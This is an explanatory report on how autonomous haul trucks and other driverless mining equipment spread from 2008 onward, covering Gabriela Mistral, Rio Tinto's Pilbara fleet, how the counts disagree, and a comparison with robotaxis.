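# What the diffusion of autonomous mining equipment shows about the pace of AI automation

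## How driverless mining equipment works and how its spread is counted

Autonomous mining equipment drills, carries or pushes rock with nobody at its controls. The best-known example is the driverless haul truck, a very large off-road truck that carries ore or waste rock out of a surface mine. The first commercial fleets started work in Chile and Australia in 2008, according to *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a study funded by the US workplace-safety institute NIOSH. Few industries have run large autonomous machines for so long. Mining therefore gives people who forecast the spread of AI a rare record of nearly two decades in which companies could buy a working product and some adopted it much sooner than others.

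### A surface mine and its haul cycle

A surface mine is an open pit that miners deepen in steps called benches. *Automation and AI Technology in Surface Mining* (Leung, Hill and Melkumyan, 2023) describes the sequence of work at the iron ore mines of the Pilbara, a hot and thinly populated region of Western Australia. Drill rigs bore a pattern of holes into a bench, crews load the holes with explosives, and the blast breaks the rock into pieces small enough to dig. Excavators, shovels or front-end loaders lift the broken rock into haul trucks. The trucks carry ore to a crusher or a stockpile, and they dump the waste rock that miners must remove to reach the ore at a separate site. Trains then take the crushed and blended ore up to 460 km to a port.

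The truck's part in this work is a loop. It backs up to the loader, takes on a load, drives to the crusher or dump, tips, and returns empty. The largest trucks carry about 360 tonnes and weigh over 250 tonnes empty, so a collision is serious even at modest speed. The loop repeats day and night on private roads, and their layout can change from one day to the next as the pit deepens and the dumps grow.

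### The same cycle without a driver

An autonomous haulage system consists of driverless trucks and the positioning system, wireless network, traffic-control software and control room that run them. According to AMC Consultants' *Considerations when implementing autonomous haulage in open cut mining*, each truck needs data on its own location, the route to its destination and the location of other equipment.

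A driverless truck finds its location by satellite positioning, and its on-board computer compares that location with a digital map of haul roads, loading areas, dumps and refuelling bays. There is little else in a pit for the truck's sensors to steer by. Teng, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scenario Engineering for Autonomous Transportation* that mine roads have no lane markings, and that their edges are vague because the road and the bank beside it are made of the same material.

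Surveyors usually update the map every day. In an example from AMC Consultants, a truck tips ore at the edge of a stockpile on Monday, and a loader digs that edge away on Tuesday. If the stockpile reopens on Wednesday without a new survey, the map still shows Monday's edge, and the truck could drive off the new one.

The central software sets the routes. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu uses one program, FrontRunner, to guide the machines and another, Dispatch, to manage the fleet, according to Equipment World's *How Komatsu's autonomous haul trucks work*. As a truck moves, the traffic-control software reserves a stretch of road ahead of it, known at the mines as its permission line. If another vehicle enters that stretch, the truck brakes.

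Loading still involves a person. Komatsu's *Autonomous haulage system* describes a touch screen in the cab of each shovel or loader that shows the position, direction and speed of every machine in the area. The operator marks where the next truck should stop, and the truck reverses to that spot. Once the tray is full, the operator releases the truck. Teng and colleagues note that trucks and shovels often work within centimetres of each other during loading, which makes it one of the more exacting parts of the loop.

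On the road, radar and laser sensors detect anything that isn't on the map. The laser sensor on trucks from Caterpillar, Komatsu's American rival, has 64 lasers on a cylinder that turns ten times a second. Together they fire more than a million pulses a second, and the reflections form a cloud of points that shows where solid objects are. Dust and snow can cause false alarms. A rock that has fallen from another truck's tray can also set off the sensors, and the truck then waits until someone comes to check and clear the road. AMC Consultants observe that a driver might have steered round the rock and radioed for a clean-up.

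The truck tips its load either at a fixed point at the crusher or along the edge of a dump, as mapped in the latest survey. It then takes a newly assigned route back to the loader.

All of this depends on the wireless network. If a vehicle loses its satellite or network signal, the trucks stop until the system can locate it again. Gaber, El Jazouli and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Haulage Systems in the Mining Industry*, warn that losing contact with a single machine can halt the whole fleet. The stop is deliberate. Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum, in *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), asks builders to design these systems so that a failed component leaves the machines in a safe condition. These safety stops reduce production, and they happen repeatedly at a mine with patchy network coverage.

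The driverless trucks share the pit with staffed water carts, graders, bulldozers and pickups. Driverless machines run in a part of the mine called the autonomous zone, which only authorised, tracked vehicles may enter. Each staffed vehicle there has satellite positioning, a network link, a button that pauses the fleet, and a screen showing where the trucks are and which stretches of road the software has reserved for them. The software also places a virtual "bubble" around each vehicle, and a truck stops if its path meets another vehicle's bubble.

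The screens help only drivers who read them correctly. In several of the collisions and near misses that Haight and Burgess-Limerick collected, drivers misread the screens or did not watch them.

### Degrees of autonomy

"Autonomous" is a loose word in mining. Caterpillar, in *Building on a 40-Year Legacy of Development Expertise* (2026), sorts its own products into four levels:

- Operator assistance automates one function while a person in the cab runs the machine. A bulldozer that adjusts the height of its own blade is an example.
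- Remote control moves the person out of the cab but leaves the driving to them, either within sight of the machine or from a distant console.
- Semi-autonomy automates part of the job. With some underground loaders, a person at a console fills the bucket, and the machine then drives to the tipping point and empties it.
- Full autonomy covers the machine's whole normal cycle, as with the driverless haul truck.

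*Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) describes a semi-autonomous bulldozer whose operator makes the first push of each job by remote control. The machine then repeats the push by itself, for up to twelve passes, before the operator has to reconnect.

Even the top level of automation is limited. The international standard for these machines, as quoted in the NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), requires a machine in autonomous mode to perform all its safety-critical and working functions without an operator's intervention, but it lets an operator supply the destination. A driverless truck does not choose what to dig or where the ore should go. It does a defined job in a defined place, and the mine works to keep both well defined.

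Regulators and manufacturers define "autonomous" differently. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's 2015 code applies the term to semi-autonomous machines as well, but not to remote-controlled ones. Some of the published counts depend on which definition is used.

Besides haul trucks, surface mines run autonomous drill rigs, and some run driverless trains. The most common automated machine underground is the load-haul-dump machine, a low loader that scoops up broken rock, carries it and dumps it. Most of these are semi-autonomous. Coal mines have partly automated the longwall, a machine that cuts along a seam.

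### What people still do

Excavators have been slow to automate. In 2023 Haight and Burgess-Limerick expected no automated excavators soon and found only operator aids in use, apparently because mines judged the cost and risk greater than the benefit. Caterpillar's 2026 description of full autonomy covers surface haulage, drilling and underground loading, but not excavators.

People work around the trucks, surveying the ground, grading and watering the roads, refuelling and repairing the machines, and inspecting the workings. They also recover stopped trucks by climbing into the cab, switching to manual mode and driving the truck away. A truck that has braked for an obstacle is in "exception" mode and may set off again when the obstacle is gone, so it is safe to approach only after someone has suspended it.

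Controllers supervise the fleet, some from the mine and a growing number from remote operations centres that may be over a thousand kilometres away. They cannot feel when the road is wet, so they rely on people in the pit to tell them when to slow the trucks.

The manufacturer Komatsu and a controller at work in the industry give different figures for how many trucks one controller can supervise. Komatsu says a staffed truck running around the clock needs five drivers to cover shifts and leave, whereas one controller per shift can supervise an entire driverless fleet. A controller quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, from interviews for a 2020 doctoral thesis, put the average at 25 trucks per controller, with a second person, the "builder", working alongside. Komatsu's comparison also counts every driver on a truck's roster but only one shift's controller. If each of the two control-room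 seats also needs five people, 25 trucks need 125 drivers when staffed and ten control-room workers when driverless. That is still a very large saving, but it doesn't count any extra staff needed for the network, sensors and daily surveys.

### Diffusion, adoption lag and the S-curve

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users after its first commercial use. An adoption lag is the time between one stage of that spread and the next, and its length depends heavily on which stages one picks. Caterpillar had two prototype driverless trucks running in a Texas quarry in the early 1990s, launched an official development programme in 2008 and put its first eight commercial trucks to work in 2013. The lag is about two decades from the prototypes and five years from the programme, and someone arguing about the pace of automation could cite either figure.

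Diffusion often follows an S-curve: a long, nearly flat start, then a steep climb, then a levelling-off as the remaining potential users run out. The usual formula is the logistic function,

share(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling, the share that will ever adopt; r sets the speed; and t₀ is the date when the share reaches half of K. Far below the ceiling, the curve looks almost the same as exponential growth, so early figures help estimate r but give almost no information about K.

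Mining equipment is at about that stage. Robarts (2025), in *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*, reports estimates by the market-research firm GlobalData for haul trucks, underground trucks, surface drills and load-haul-dump machines taken together. The estimated share that was autonomous, autonomous-ready or remotely operated rose from less than 1% in 2020 to 4.2% in 2025. Autonomous-ready machines are built or fitted to run without a driver, whether or not they do so.

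Suppose the 2020 figure was exactly 1%. If the ceiling is every machine in the world, a logistic curve through the two figures reaches half its ceiling ten or eleven years after 2025. If the ceiling is one machine in ten, the curve reaches half its ceiling within a year of 2025, and growth then starts to slow. Both curves fit the two figures, so anyone projecting further has to estimate the ceiling from other information, such as how many mines are large enough to justify the system.

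### Three ways to measure the spread

The simplest measure is the number of autonomous machines in use. It shows the size of the industry that builds and runs them, but not how much of the world's fleet they make up. Their share of all mining machines shows this and is the natural quantity to plot on an S-curve. A third measure, the share of mines with at least one autonomous machine, tracks buyers' decisions. It gives the same weight to a mine trying out one underground loader as to China's Baishihu coal mine, where GlobalData counted 420 autonomous trucks.

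These measures can rank countries quite differently. For 2022, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite 183 installations of autonomous and semi-autonomous fleets worldwide, 44% of them in Australia and 16% in Canada. They also cite 1,070 autonomous haul trucks in operation, about two-thirds of them (706) in Australia. Canada looks more important in the first count because most of its installations were underground, where fleets tend to be smaller than surface truck fleets.

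Driverless equipment is also unevenly spread among mines. GlobalData's 2025 estimates covered almost 300 mines with at least one qualifying machine, and ten of those mines held 30% of the equipment. Calculating the share of all mines that use such equipment requires a total number of mines, which varies widely depending on whether it includes quarries and small pits.

### Why the counts disagree

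Published totals differ even when they seem to measure the same thing, partly because some include machines that still have drivers. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 autonomous and autonomous-ready surface trucks worldwide in July 2026, so its total is an upper bound on the number running without drivers. The 4.2% share is an even looser measure because it includes remotely operated machines, which Western Australia's code does not class as autonomous.

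Manufacturers may also report cumulative deliveries. Komatsu's *Loading and haulage solutions* reports more than 900 autonomous trucks "commissioned" by October 2025, a total that would still include any truck since scrapped or returned to manual driving. An older, undated Komatsu page lists 579 trucks in operation. Caterpillar's January 2026 figure of more than 820 is also for trucks in operation, so adding it to Komatsu's 900 would mix trucks in operation with trucks ever commissioned.

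A count can also rise because the counters searched more thoroughly. Mining Technology, a trade publication, reports that GlobalData's total for China rose from 562 trucks in July 2024 to 2,090 a year later. Much of that increase is probably real. But David Kurtz, GlobalData's head of mining research, spoke of the number "identified" in China, and anyone counting from public reports will learn of some fleets well after they start work.

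Counts of driverless trucks also don't adjust for size. The trade magazine Skillings lists a driverless model from the Chinese company EACON that carries 136 tonnes, against 360 for the big Pilbara trucks. A mine needs more than two and a half of the smaller trucks to move as much rock per trip, and each one adds as much to the count as a big truck. Tonnes hauled would be a fairer measure, but the manufacturers publish those as running totals too, with more than 10 billion for Komatsu and more than 11 billion for Caterpillar. These totals would keep rising even if mines stopped buying the trucks.

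## The first driverless truck fleets and why mines came before public roads

Caterpillar and Komatsu both tested driverless trucks more than a decade before they sold any. Caterpillar dates its start to the mid-1980s, when its engineers began working with satellite positioning. Later that decade it partnered with Carnegie Mellon University, a leading centre of robotics research, and around 1989 it tested its first driverless trucks at a proving ground in Arizona. The two prototypes then went to the Texas quarry. Equipment World's *Cat Deploys First Self-Driving 777 Dump Truck for Aggregates Industry* dates their trial to 1994 and 1995, slightly later than Caterpillar does, and reports that they hauled more than 5,000 production loads over a 2.6-mile (4.2 km) course.

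In 1996 Caterpillar showed a video of the driverless quarry trucks at MINExpo, the mining industry's largest trade fair. According to Walker's *Autonomy Gradually Gains Momentum*, a 2014 survey for the trade magazine E&MJ, visitors to the company's demonstration centre in Arizona could also watch another truck drive itself. Caterpillar did not have a commercial driverless fleet at work until 2013, seventeen years after the trade fair.

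Komatsu had studied driverless trucks since the 1970s and held its first major trial at an Australian coal mine in 1995. The system could manage at most four trucks. Takao Nagai, Komatsu's general manager for autonomous haulage, said in 2010 that a bigger fleet needed fleet-management software, which Komatsu had almost no experience writing. In 1996 the company bought a stake in Modular Mining Systems, an American firm that wrote dispatching software for mines, and it took full ownership in 2003.

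Komatsu's management approved a plan to develop driverless trucks for large mines in 2002. In December 2005 the company began testing five trucks at Radomiro Tomic, a copper mine belonging to Codelco, Chile's state-owned producer. In January 2008 it formally delivered 11 trucks to Gabriela Mistral, a new Codelco copper mine usually known as Gaby. These were the first commercial driverless fleet, and Gaby was the first surface mine to use driverless trucks for all its haulage.

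Caterpillar launched its formal programme in the same year. Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute described its role as adapting more than a decade of self-driving vehicle research to Caterpillar's two largest haul trucks. Walker reports that four trucks ran as a fleet in Arizona in 2010, and three went to BHP's Navajo coal mine in New Mexico the next year. Over 21 months they moved nearly 2.3 million cubic metres of waste material for a land-restoration project. Better path planning and higher top speeds shortened their round trips, and changes to the software and the mine's procedures raised truck utilisation by about 20%. The trucks could already drive themselves when they arrived, so the gain gives some idea of how much work was still needed to make them a useful fleet.

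The eight commercial trucks that followed in 2013 went to Western Australia, almost certainly to Fortescue's Solomon iron ore operation. Mining Magazine's *Letting the Cat out of the bag* dates Fortescue's adoption to 2012, when the companies signed their agreement, and Walker puts the initial fleet at six.

Komatsu and Caterpillar moved at about the same speed once they had committed to a product. Komatsu took a little over five years from approval to its first commercial fleet, and Caterpillar took about five. They differed more in how long they waited before committing. Komatsu made its decision about seven years after its 1995 trial, while Caterpillar's programme came about thirteen years after the Texas quarry.

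### What was missing in the 1990s

The Texas trucks could already drive themselves along a known course around a quarry, but a commercial fleet also needed accurate positioning, a dependable network, better sensors, software to coordinate the trucks, and a buyer.

Satellite positioning alone can be metres out even in ideal conditions, according to *Industry Analysis of Autonomous Mine Haul Truck Commercialization* (Brundrett, 2014), a master's project at Simon Fraser University. That is too imprecise for a truck that has to stop within reach of a shovel. Komatsu's commercial system corrects the error with real-time kinematic positioning. A fixed receiver at a surveyed point compares its known location with the satellite reading and radios the correction to the trucks, locating them to within centimetres. If the signal drops out, the truck estimates its position from its own movement, but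 Brundrett reports that after ten seconds without satellites even the most sophisticated inertial sensors can be about a metre out.

Positioning was probably not the main gap, however. In Caterpillar's *Cat autonomous mining trucks haul one billion tonnes*, Michael Murphy, a chief engineer at the company, recalls that it was an early user of satellite guidance and used it successfully in several applications.

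Neither maker says when wireless networks became good enough. Larger fleets depended on them more, since every vehicle in the pit has to stay connected. A network that could serve two trucks on a fixed course might not have covered a whole working pit.

Sensors improved through research on cars. In 2007 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest called the Urban Challenge. Carnegie Mellon won it with a Chevrolet Tahoe that Caterpillar had helped to equip. The cars had to handle traffic and avoid obstacles while carrying out simulated supply missions, which is much harder than following a known course. Caterpillar started its mining programme within months.

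The best-documented gap is in fleet software, and the lack of it had limited Komatsu to four trucks in 1995. Brundrett observes that the makers with the most advanced fleet-management systems were also the first to move into driverless haulage. Hitachi fits this pattern, having bought a stake in Wenco, another dispatching firm, in 2009 and begun a three-truck trial in Queensland in 2013.

Caterpillar also says its customers began to see the value of driverless trucks around 2007, when a mining boom had made drivers scarce and expensive at remote sites. It says some 40 engineering projects in the late 1990s and early 2000s had prepared it to meet that demand, though a company has reason to describe a long gap as preparation. Demand and the technology arrived at nearly the same time, so it is hard to tell how much sooner the engineers would have finished if mining companies had been asking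 for the trucks in 1996.

### Gabriela Mistral's early years

Komatsu reported that the 11 trucks at Gaby moved 48.5 million tonnes in the 2008/09 fiscal year, about half of it ore, or 4.4 million tonnes a truck. By 2013 the mine had 17 trucks. *Mine Planning for Autonomous Haulage System* (Navarrete Fernandez, 2013), a presentation by a Codelco employee at the mine, gives their combined capacity as 210,000 tonnes a day, or 4.5 million tonnes a truck over a full year. Nearly all the growth came from adding trucks. The trucks' performance may have improved more than these figures suggest, since hauls tend to lengthen as a pit deepens.

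The work was very repetitive. The loading points were on average 3.2 km from the crusher and 3.1 km from the waste dumps. With loads of about 300 tonnes, moving 210,000 tonnes a day would take about 700 trips, or one every 35 minutes for each truck. The fleet would have matched the entire Texas trial in about a week.

Codelco had to change the mine to suit the driverless trucks, and Navarrete Fernandez describes three stages. At first Codelco planned and ran the mine in the conventional way. It then adapted daily operations to the trucks but kept its old planning methods. In the third stage, the planners designed the mine for driverless haulage, choosing road widths, curves and speeds to get the most from the trucks. Each week they also forecast the trucks' performance from the planned road layout. Navarrete Fernandez judged the first five years a success, and the division had decided to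 keep the system until the ore ran out.

The trucks were slower and less adaptable than good drivers, as their suppliers acknowledged. Nagai said in 2010 that Komatsu had to limit their speed for safety, and that veteran drivers could get more out of a truck. Peter Carter, then president of Modular, was working on software to help the trucks deal with bulldozers, graders and water carts. He said that if this work succeeded, they should come very close to the performance of staffed trucks. In its slides on the risks of mining robots, AMTC (2010), a mining-technology centre at the University of Chile, listed the same trade-off, that extreme safety could mean lower performance than human operators achieve.

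Manuel Reyes-Jara, a professor at the same university, described two further difficulties in Minería Chilena's *Camiones mineros gigantes en tamaño y relevancia* (2014). The first was that driverless trucks keep a mine to its extraction plan, but managers also have monthly and quarterly targets. To meet those targets, Reyes-Jara said, mines needed to switch trucks to manual and send them to ore that the plan had reserved for later, which somewhat reduced the deposit's long-term value. The second was that the trucks could not easily steer round fallen rock, so mines had to maintain their ramps better and shape the pit walls to shed less material. The only commercial driverless fleet in Chile that Walker's survey lists was at Gaby, though Reyes-Jara did not name the mine.

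Whether such trucks moved more rock than staffed ones was still in dispute, and much of the evidence came from simulations:

- Parreira, in *An interactive simulation model to compare an autonomous haulage truck system*, with a staffed one, found that the driverless fleet produced 21.3% more. The trucks drove more slowly than people do, but they spent less time in queues and took no breaks.
- *Simulación de transporte autónomo*, a University of Chile thesis, found 14.85% less output from the driverless fleet. The trucks were in effective use for more of the time, but they stopped for any event on the route.
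- *Evaluación y simulación de sistemas de transporte basados en tecnología Autónoma*, on a separable part of Chile's Escondida mine, found almost no difference. Driverless trucks moved 94.1% of the planned daily tonnage and staffed trucks 95.7%.

Parreira checked the staffed half of the model against four days of records from an unnamed mine. Brundrett later mistakenly cited the 21% gain as a finding from real driverless-truck data. The first two simulations differ on whether a fleet loses the most time to drivers' breaks or to safety stops, and only records from working mines could settle that.

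In *Evaluación económica camiones autónomos vs convencionales*, a master's thesis on the first mine with an entirely driverless fleet, Braga Calderón (2021) complained that real data of this kind were still scarce and came largely from the supplier. Using costs from 2018 and 2019, the thesis estimated that haulage cost US$0.50 a tonne at a driverless operation and US$0.57 at a conventional one. This is a saving of 12% a decade after the launch, though differences between the two operations may account for part of it.

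Gaby had the advantage of being new. Walker notes that driverless haulage is simpler to introduce when it is part of a mine's original design, and that most early fleets went into new pits. Codelco was slower to bring driverless trucks to its older mines. In 2020 its chief executive, Octavio Araneda, still called autonomous trucks in the pits "the big step still remaining", according to Engineering News' *Codelco presses ahead with automation plans to bolster copper production*.

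### What a mine had that a public road did not

The first driverless trucks on public roads began commercial work in the United States in 2025, seventeen years after Gaby opened, according to *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), part of the International Energy Agency's annual review of electric vehicles. Driverless taxis are further along. Their number more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 in about 20 cities, most of them in China and the United States.

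These services provide a test of the usual explanations for why mines went first. If driverless vehicles now run commercially without an advantage that mines have, that advantage is not necessary, though it may have been with the technology of 2008.

A mining company owns the roads, the trucks and most of what a truck might hit. It can widen a ramp or ease a curve when the trucks need it, as Codelco did, and because it both pays for the changes and gets the benefit, it can make that decision alone. Private roads made driverless trucks easier to introduce, but driverless vehicles don't require them, since robotaxi companies now operate commercially on city streets they can't redesign.

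**Repeated routes.** Driving the same short route all day made mine trucks easier to automate, but robotaxis operate without a fixed route. They do stay inside a defined area, such as a single city, which their operator has prepared for. The IEA expects driverless freight trucks to spread first on runs between logistics hubs, which are more like mine routes, and expects the more varied routes of urban delivery to hold them back for the next decade. Cars that can drive themselves anywhere are not in sight, so a limited operating area still looks necessary.

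An open pit usually gives trucks a clear view of navigation satellites, while tall buildings in cities block or distort the signals. Early developers of driverless mining trucks therefore didn't have to solve the hard problem of locating a vehicle without reliable satellite signals. Others have since solved it for robotaxis in large cities and for semi-autonomous loaders underground, where there is no satellite signal.

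A mine's autonomous zone limits the number of bystanders and gives the mine control over every vehicle inside. Brundrett points out that on a public road, one vehicle cannot make another stop. In 2014, many of the people involved believed that sensors alone would never be cheap or reliable enough for driverless cars, and that the cars would also need data radioed from other vehicles and from the roadside.

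The first driverless mining fleets probably needed total control of the traffic around them. In 2018, Komatsu was still planning the improvements that would let staffed haul trucks of any make work safely among its driverless ones, as *Construction Sales* reported in *Komatsu celebrates decade of autonomous operation*. Robotaxis in 2026 operate without that control, sharing the streets with pedestrians, cyclists and ordinary cars that send them no data.

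Better sensing was expensive at first, but this mattered less for mines because their trucks already cost so much. Google's test car of 2012 carried about $150,000 of navigation equipment, far more than most cars are worth. A large haul truck cost about $4 million in 2014, so the same equipment would have added less than 4% to its price. Road vehicles had to wait for costs to fall. The first robotaxi from Waymo, the market leader in the United States, had 40 sensors and cost more than $100,000. Waymo's vehicles now cost around $70,000, and the Chinese company Baidu says it can build one for under $30,000. Rides still cost more than ordinary ride-hailing in both countries, although the gap has narrowed.

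Mining companies deal with a workplace regulator rather than road law, and members of the public are rarely present at mines. Western Australia's code of practice for autonomous mining dates from 2015, seven years after the first driverless trucks began work there. Carmakers faced lawmakers much earlier in the technology's development. By 2014, four American states had passed laws permitting autonomous cars, but all four required a driver ready to take over, and liability for accidents was unsettled.

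Road law has since changed, slowly, to allow driverless vehicles. The IEA lists city-by-city testing and approval among the obstacles to robotaxis, along with cost, fragmented regulation and public acceptance. The legal advantage of mines was mainly speed, because a company could get approval for a site without also having to satisfy a series of cities.

Robotaxis also resemble mine trucks in that one company runs the whole fleet, monitors it and updates its software. Responsibility never passes to a passenger. Privately owned cars work differently. About half of the new cars sold in 2025 could steer and control their own speed, but the driver had to stay alert. A few models let drivers look away in certain conditions, with legal responsibility passing to the manufacturer while the system was on. Mercedes-Benz, the first to sell such a system, dropped it from its latest model update in early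 2026, and BMW reportedly plans to do the same. Cost and narrow operating limits also counted against these systems, so the transfer of legal responsibility was not their only problem. Still, the driverless services that have reached commercial use, in pits and on streets, all have a central operator and a limited area. These look like the strongest candidates for necessary conditions, although a single successful service without one of them would show that it isn't necessary.

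Although mines had a head start, the 8,000 robotaxis already outnumber the 5,684 surface mining trucks that GlobalData counted in July 2026, some of which still had drivers. There are far more taxis than haul trucks to replace, and robotaxis remain a small part of the world's taxi and ride-hailing fleet.

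## Rio Tinto's trucks and trains in the Pilbara

In January 2008, the month Komatsu delivered its trucks to Gaby, the British and Australian company Rio Tinto (2008) announced an alliance with Komatsu to run driverless trucks at its iron ore mines in the Pilbara. It planned to commission the system by the end of the year and extend it to other mines by 2010. The first trucks started on time, but the extension took far longer, and driverless trucks made up only a fifth of the fleet in 2016. Evans put the share at more than 90% in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* (August 2026).

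### From five trucks to most of the fleet

The trial began in December 2008 with five trucks in one pit at the West Angelas mine. *Transitioning to Autonomy Workshop*, a set of slides by a Rio Tinto manager (Russell, 2015), reports that the company committed $50–100 million to it. That is $10–20 million a truck, several times the price of the truck. Rio Tinto spent much of the money finding out whether the trucks were at least as safe as staffed ones and created more value than other investments would. iTnews' *Rio Tinto prepares mine for driverless trucks* reports that the five trucks covered about 570,000 km in 897 days, or 127 km a day each. That is about half the distance the trucks at Gaby would have driven at full capacity.

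In June 2011 the company moved the five trucks to its Yandicoogina mine and added five new ones, as its iron ore chief, Andrew Harding, recalled in Mining Digital's *Mine of the Future* (2014). It had originally planned a fleet of ten. Later that year Rio Tinto decided to buy 150, with deliveries from 2012, according to International Business Times' *Rio Tinto to Buy 150 Driverless Trucks in the Next 4 Years*.

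Rio Tinto's fleet of driverless trucks grew quickly at first, but growth slowed after 2014. By May 2013 the company had 19 of them at two mines and had trained more than 270 employees for the new system, according to ProcessOnline's *Rio Tinto moves 100 million tonnes using autonomous haul trucks* (2013). A year later it had 53, as iTnews' *Rio Tinto grows driverless truck fleet* reported. Its 2014 annual report listed 57: 25 at Nammuldi, 19 at Hope Downs 4 and 13 at Yandicoogina. Its *2016 Annual report* lists 72, less than half of the 150 that Komatsu was due to deliver by then.

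The slow years coincided with a slump in the iron ore price, which averaged about $97 a tonne in 2014 and about $56 in 2015. Rio Tinto had so far bought its driverless trucks new, mostly for mines it was opening or expanding, and it was now postponing new mines. Greg Lilleyman, its head of technology, told investors at Rio Tinto's *2015 Iron Ore Seminar* (2015) that the company had reviewed its plans in 2013 and decided to expand existing mines instead of building two large new ones, Silvergrass and Koodaideri. It also needed fewer trucks for the same work, because its existing trucks were running more hours and carrying bigger loads. With few new trucks to buy, the company could add driverless ones quickly only by converting staffed trucks, and it was still evaluating that at the end of 2016.

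Rio Tinto made the decision a year later, in December 2017, when it signed agreements to convert 48 trucks, two-thirds as many as it had put to work in the first eight years. Constructionsales' *Rio Tinto kicks automation plan into gear* describes a plan to convert 29 Komatsu trucks at the Brockman 4 mine between 2018 and mid-2019, after which the whole mine would run without drivers. The other 19 were Caterpillar trucks at Marandoo. Caterpillar (2017) expected to convert the first few in mid-2018 and finish by the end of 2019.

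According to *Rio Tinto speeds up driverless fleet expansion in Australia*, a 2018 news report, the company had more than 80 driverless trucks and planned to have over 140 by the end of 2019. That put it about four years behind the 2011 plan. A reporter who visited one of the mines around 2024 for the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* put the fleet at more than 360. The company added about nine trucks a year up to 2016 and nearly fifty a year between 2018 and 2024.

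| Date | Driverless trucks | Share of Pilbara truck fleet | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2008 | 5 (trial) | not given | Mining Digital |
| May 2013 | 19 | not given | ProcessOnline |
| Early 2014 | 53 | not given | iTnews |
| End of 2014 | 57 | not given | Rio Tinto |
| End of 2016 | 72 | 20% | Rio Tinto |
| Mid-2018 | over 80 | not given | *Rio Tinto speeds up driverless fleet expansion in Australia* |
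| Around 2024 | over 360 | about 84% | BBC |
| August 2026 | not given | over 90% | Evans |

The shares are only approximate. In February 2025, Madlangbayan and Thorne (2025), analysts at S&P Global, put the figure at about 80%, lower than the BBC's earlier one, perhaps because they rounded or used older data. The broad pattern is still clear. Rio Tinto took eight years to automate the first fifth of its trucks and roughly eight more to pass four-fifths. It had a working product throughout, and most of the acceleration came after it began converting trucks it already owned.

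### Converted mines and Gudai-Darri

Koodaideri, one of the two mines that Rio Tinto postponed in 2013, opened in mid-2022 under the name Gudai-Darri. The company planned it around automation. According to International Finance's *How robotics is changing the mining industry*, nearly two dozen driverless trucks hauled the ore, driverless water carts kept down the dust, robots moved samples around the laboratory, and driverless trains took the ore to port.

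Gudai-Darri, like Gaby, was a new mine, so it had no production to interrupt and no crew to retrain. At a converted mine, staffed and driverless machines may have to share the site for a time, which reduces the benefit. Rio Tinto told the BBC that its driverless trucks can go faster with fewer staffed machines around them. A company that converts half a mine pays for a complete network and control room but gets less than half of the gain, which is a good reason to convert the whole mine at once, as Rio Tinto planned at Brockman 4.

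The difference also shows in the supporting machines. Gudai-Darri had driverless water carts from the start. Greater Nammuldi, a group of older mines with more than 50 driverless trucks, was still testing its first one around 2024, alongside carts with drivers. It also kept a few haul trucks with drivers in a separate area.

Gudai-Darri opened some months late and over budget despite its automation, partly because Rio Tinto could not find enough construction workers. In June 2021 the company had expected production to begin building up in early 2022, towards a capacity of 43 million tonnes a year. The mine later exceeded that capacity, reaching an annual rate of 50 million tonnes during 2024, according to Rio Tinto's *Fourth quarter operations report* (2025).

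The mine was designed around automation, but it still opened with about 600 workers on site and more than 70 in Perth. That is several times the roughly 120 drivers that two dozen staffed trucks would have needed, at Komatsu's figure of five per truck.

These figures don't show whether Gudai-Darri's trucks work longer or more cheaply than those at converted mines. The mine also added only modestly to the rollout, opening with fewer driverless trucks than the 29 that Rio Tinto planned to convert in about a year and a half at Brockman 4 alone.

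### Why drivers are expensive in the Pilbara

Nobody lives permanently at Greater Nammuldi, which is about two hours by air from Perth. Around 400 people are on site at any time, and they work for four to eight days before flying home. Rio Tinto pays for their flights, beds and meals as well as their wages. While the BBC's reporter was waiting to leave, the airline cancelled the last flight of the day, and the mine had to feed and house 150 extra people.

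Harding told investors that employees accounted for 36% of operating costs in the Pilbara in the first half of 2015, and contractors and other outside services for another 21%. Only some of these people drove trucks, but automating one truck removes the wages, flights and accommodation of about five drivers.

Staffed trucks also run day and night, but they stop for meal breaks, shift changes and driver absences. Rio Tinto reported that its driverless trucks worked about 1,000 more hours a year than staffed ones, or about 2.7 more hours a day.

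The value of those hours depends on what limits the mine's output. If the crusher, the railway or the port is already full, extra truck hours let the company move the same rock with fewer trucks. If trucks are the bottleneck, the extra hours are worth much more because they let the company produce and sell more ore. Rio Tinto's Pilbara business had an operating margin of 61% before interest, tax and depreciation in early 2015, even after the iron ore price had fallen sharply.

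Matthew Holcz, who runs Rio Tinto's Pilbara mines, told the BBC that safety was the biggest reason for the technology. The savings and the safety benefits both come from taking people out of the trucks, so the company never had to choose between them.

### What Rio Tinto measured

Almost all the published results come from Rio Tinto itself, and the comparison behind them changes from year to year:

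- For 2014, the company compared Hope Downs 4 with whichever of its staffed Pilbara mines used its trucks most fully. Hope Downs 4 beat that mine's effective utilisation, roughly the share of time that trucks spend working, by 14%. Its loading and haulage costs fell by about 13%.
- In 2015, Harding gave an average advantage of 12% in utilisation for driverless fleets over staffed ones. He attributed it mainly to the end of breaks, absences and shift changes. The average leaves out the initial period when each fleet was building up to normal work.
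- For 2016, the company reported the 1,000 extra hours, and costs 15% lower than those of "comparable" staffed trucks. It did not explain what made them comparable.
- Around 2024, Holcz estimated the productivity gain at about 15%.

Beating the best of the staffed mines by 14% is a good result, but it comes from one site that had only recently opened. Such figures tend to lose their context as others repeat them. For example, Leung and colleagues, citing a report for an intergovernmental forum on mining, give the 13% and 14% as results for Rio Tinto as a whole.

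Fortescue has claimed a larger gain. Its chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said the company would need 240 staffed trucks to match the output of its 190 driverless ones, which means each driverless truck does 26% more work. This is also a company's own estimate, and it relies on a comparison with a staffed fleet that Fortescue no longer had.

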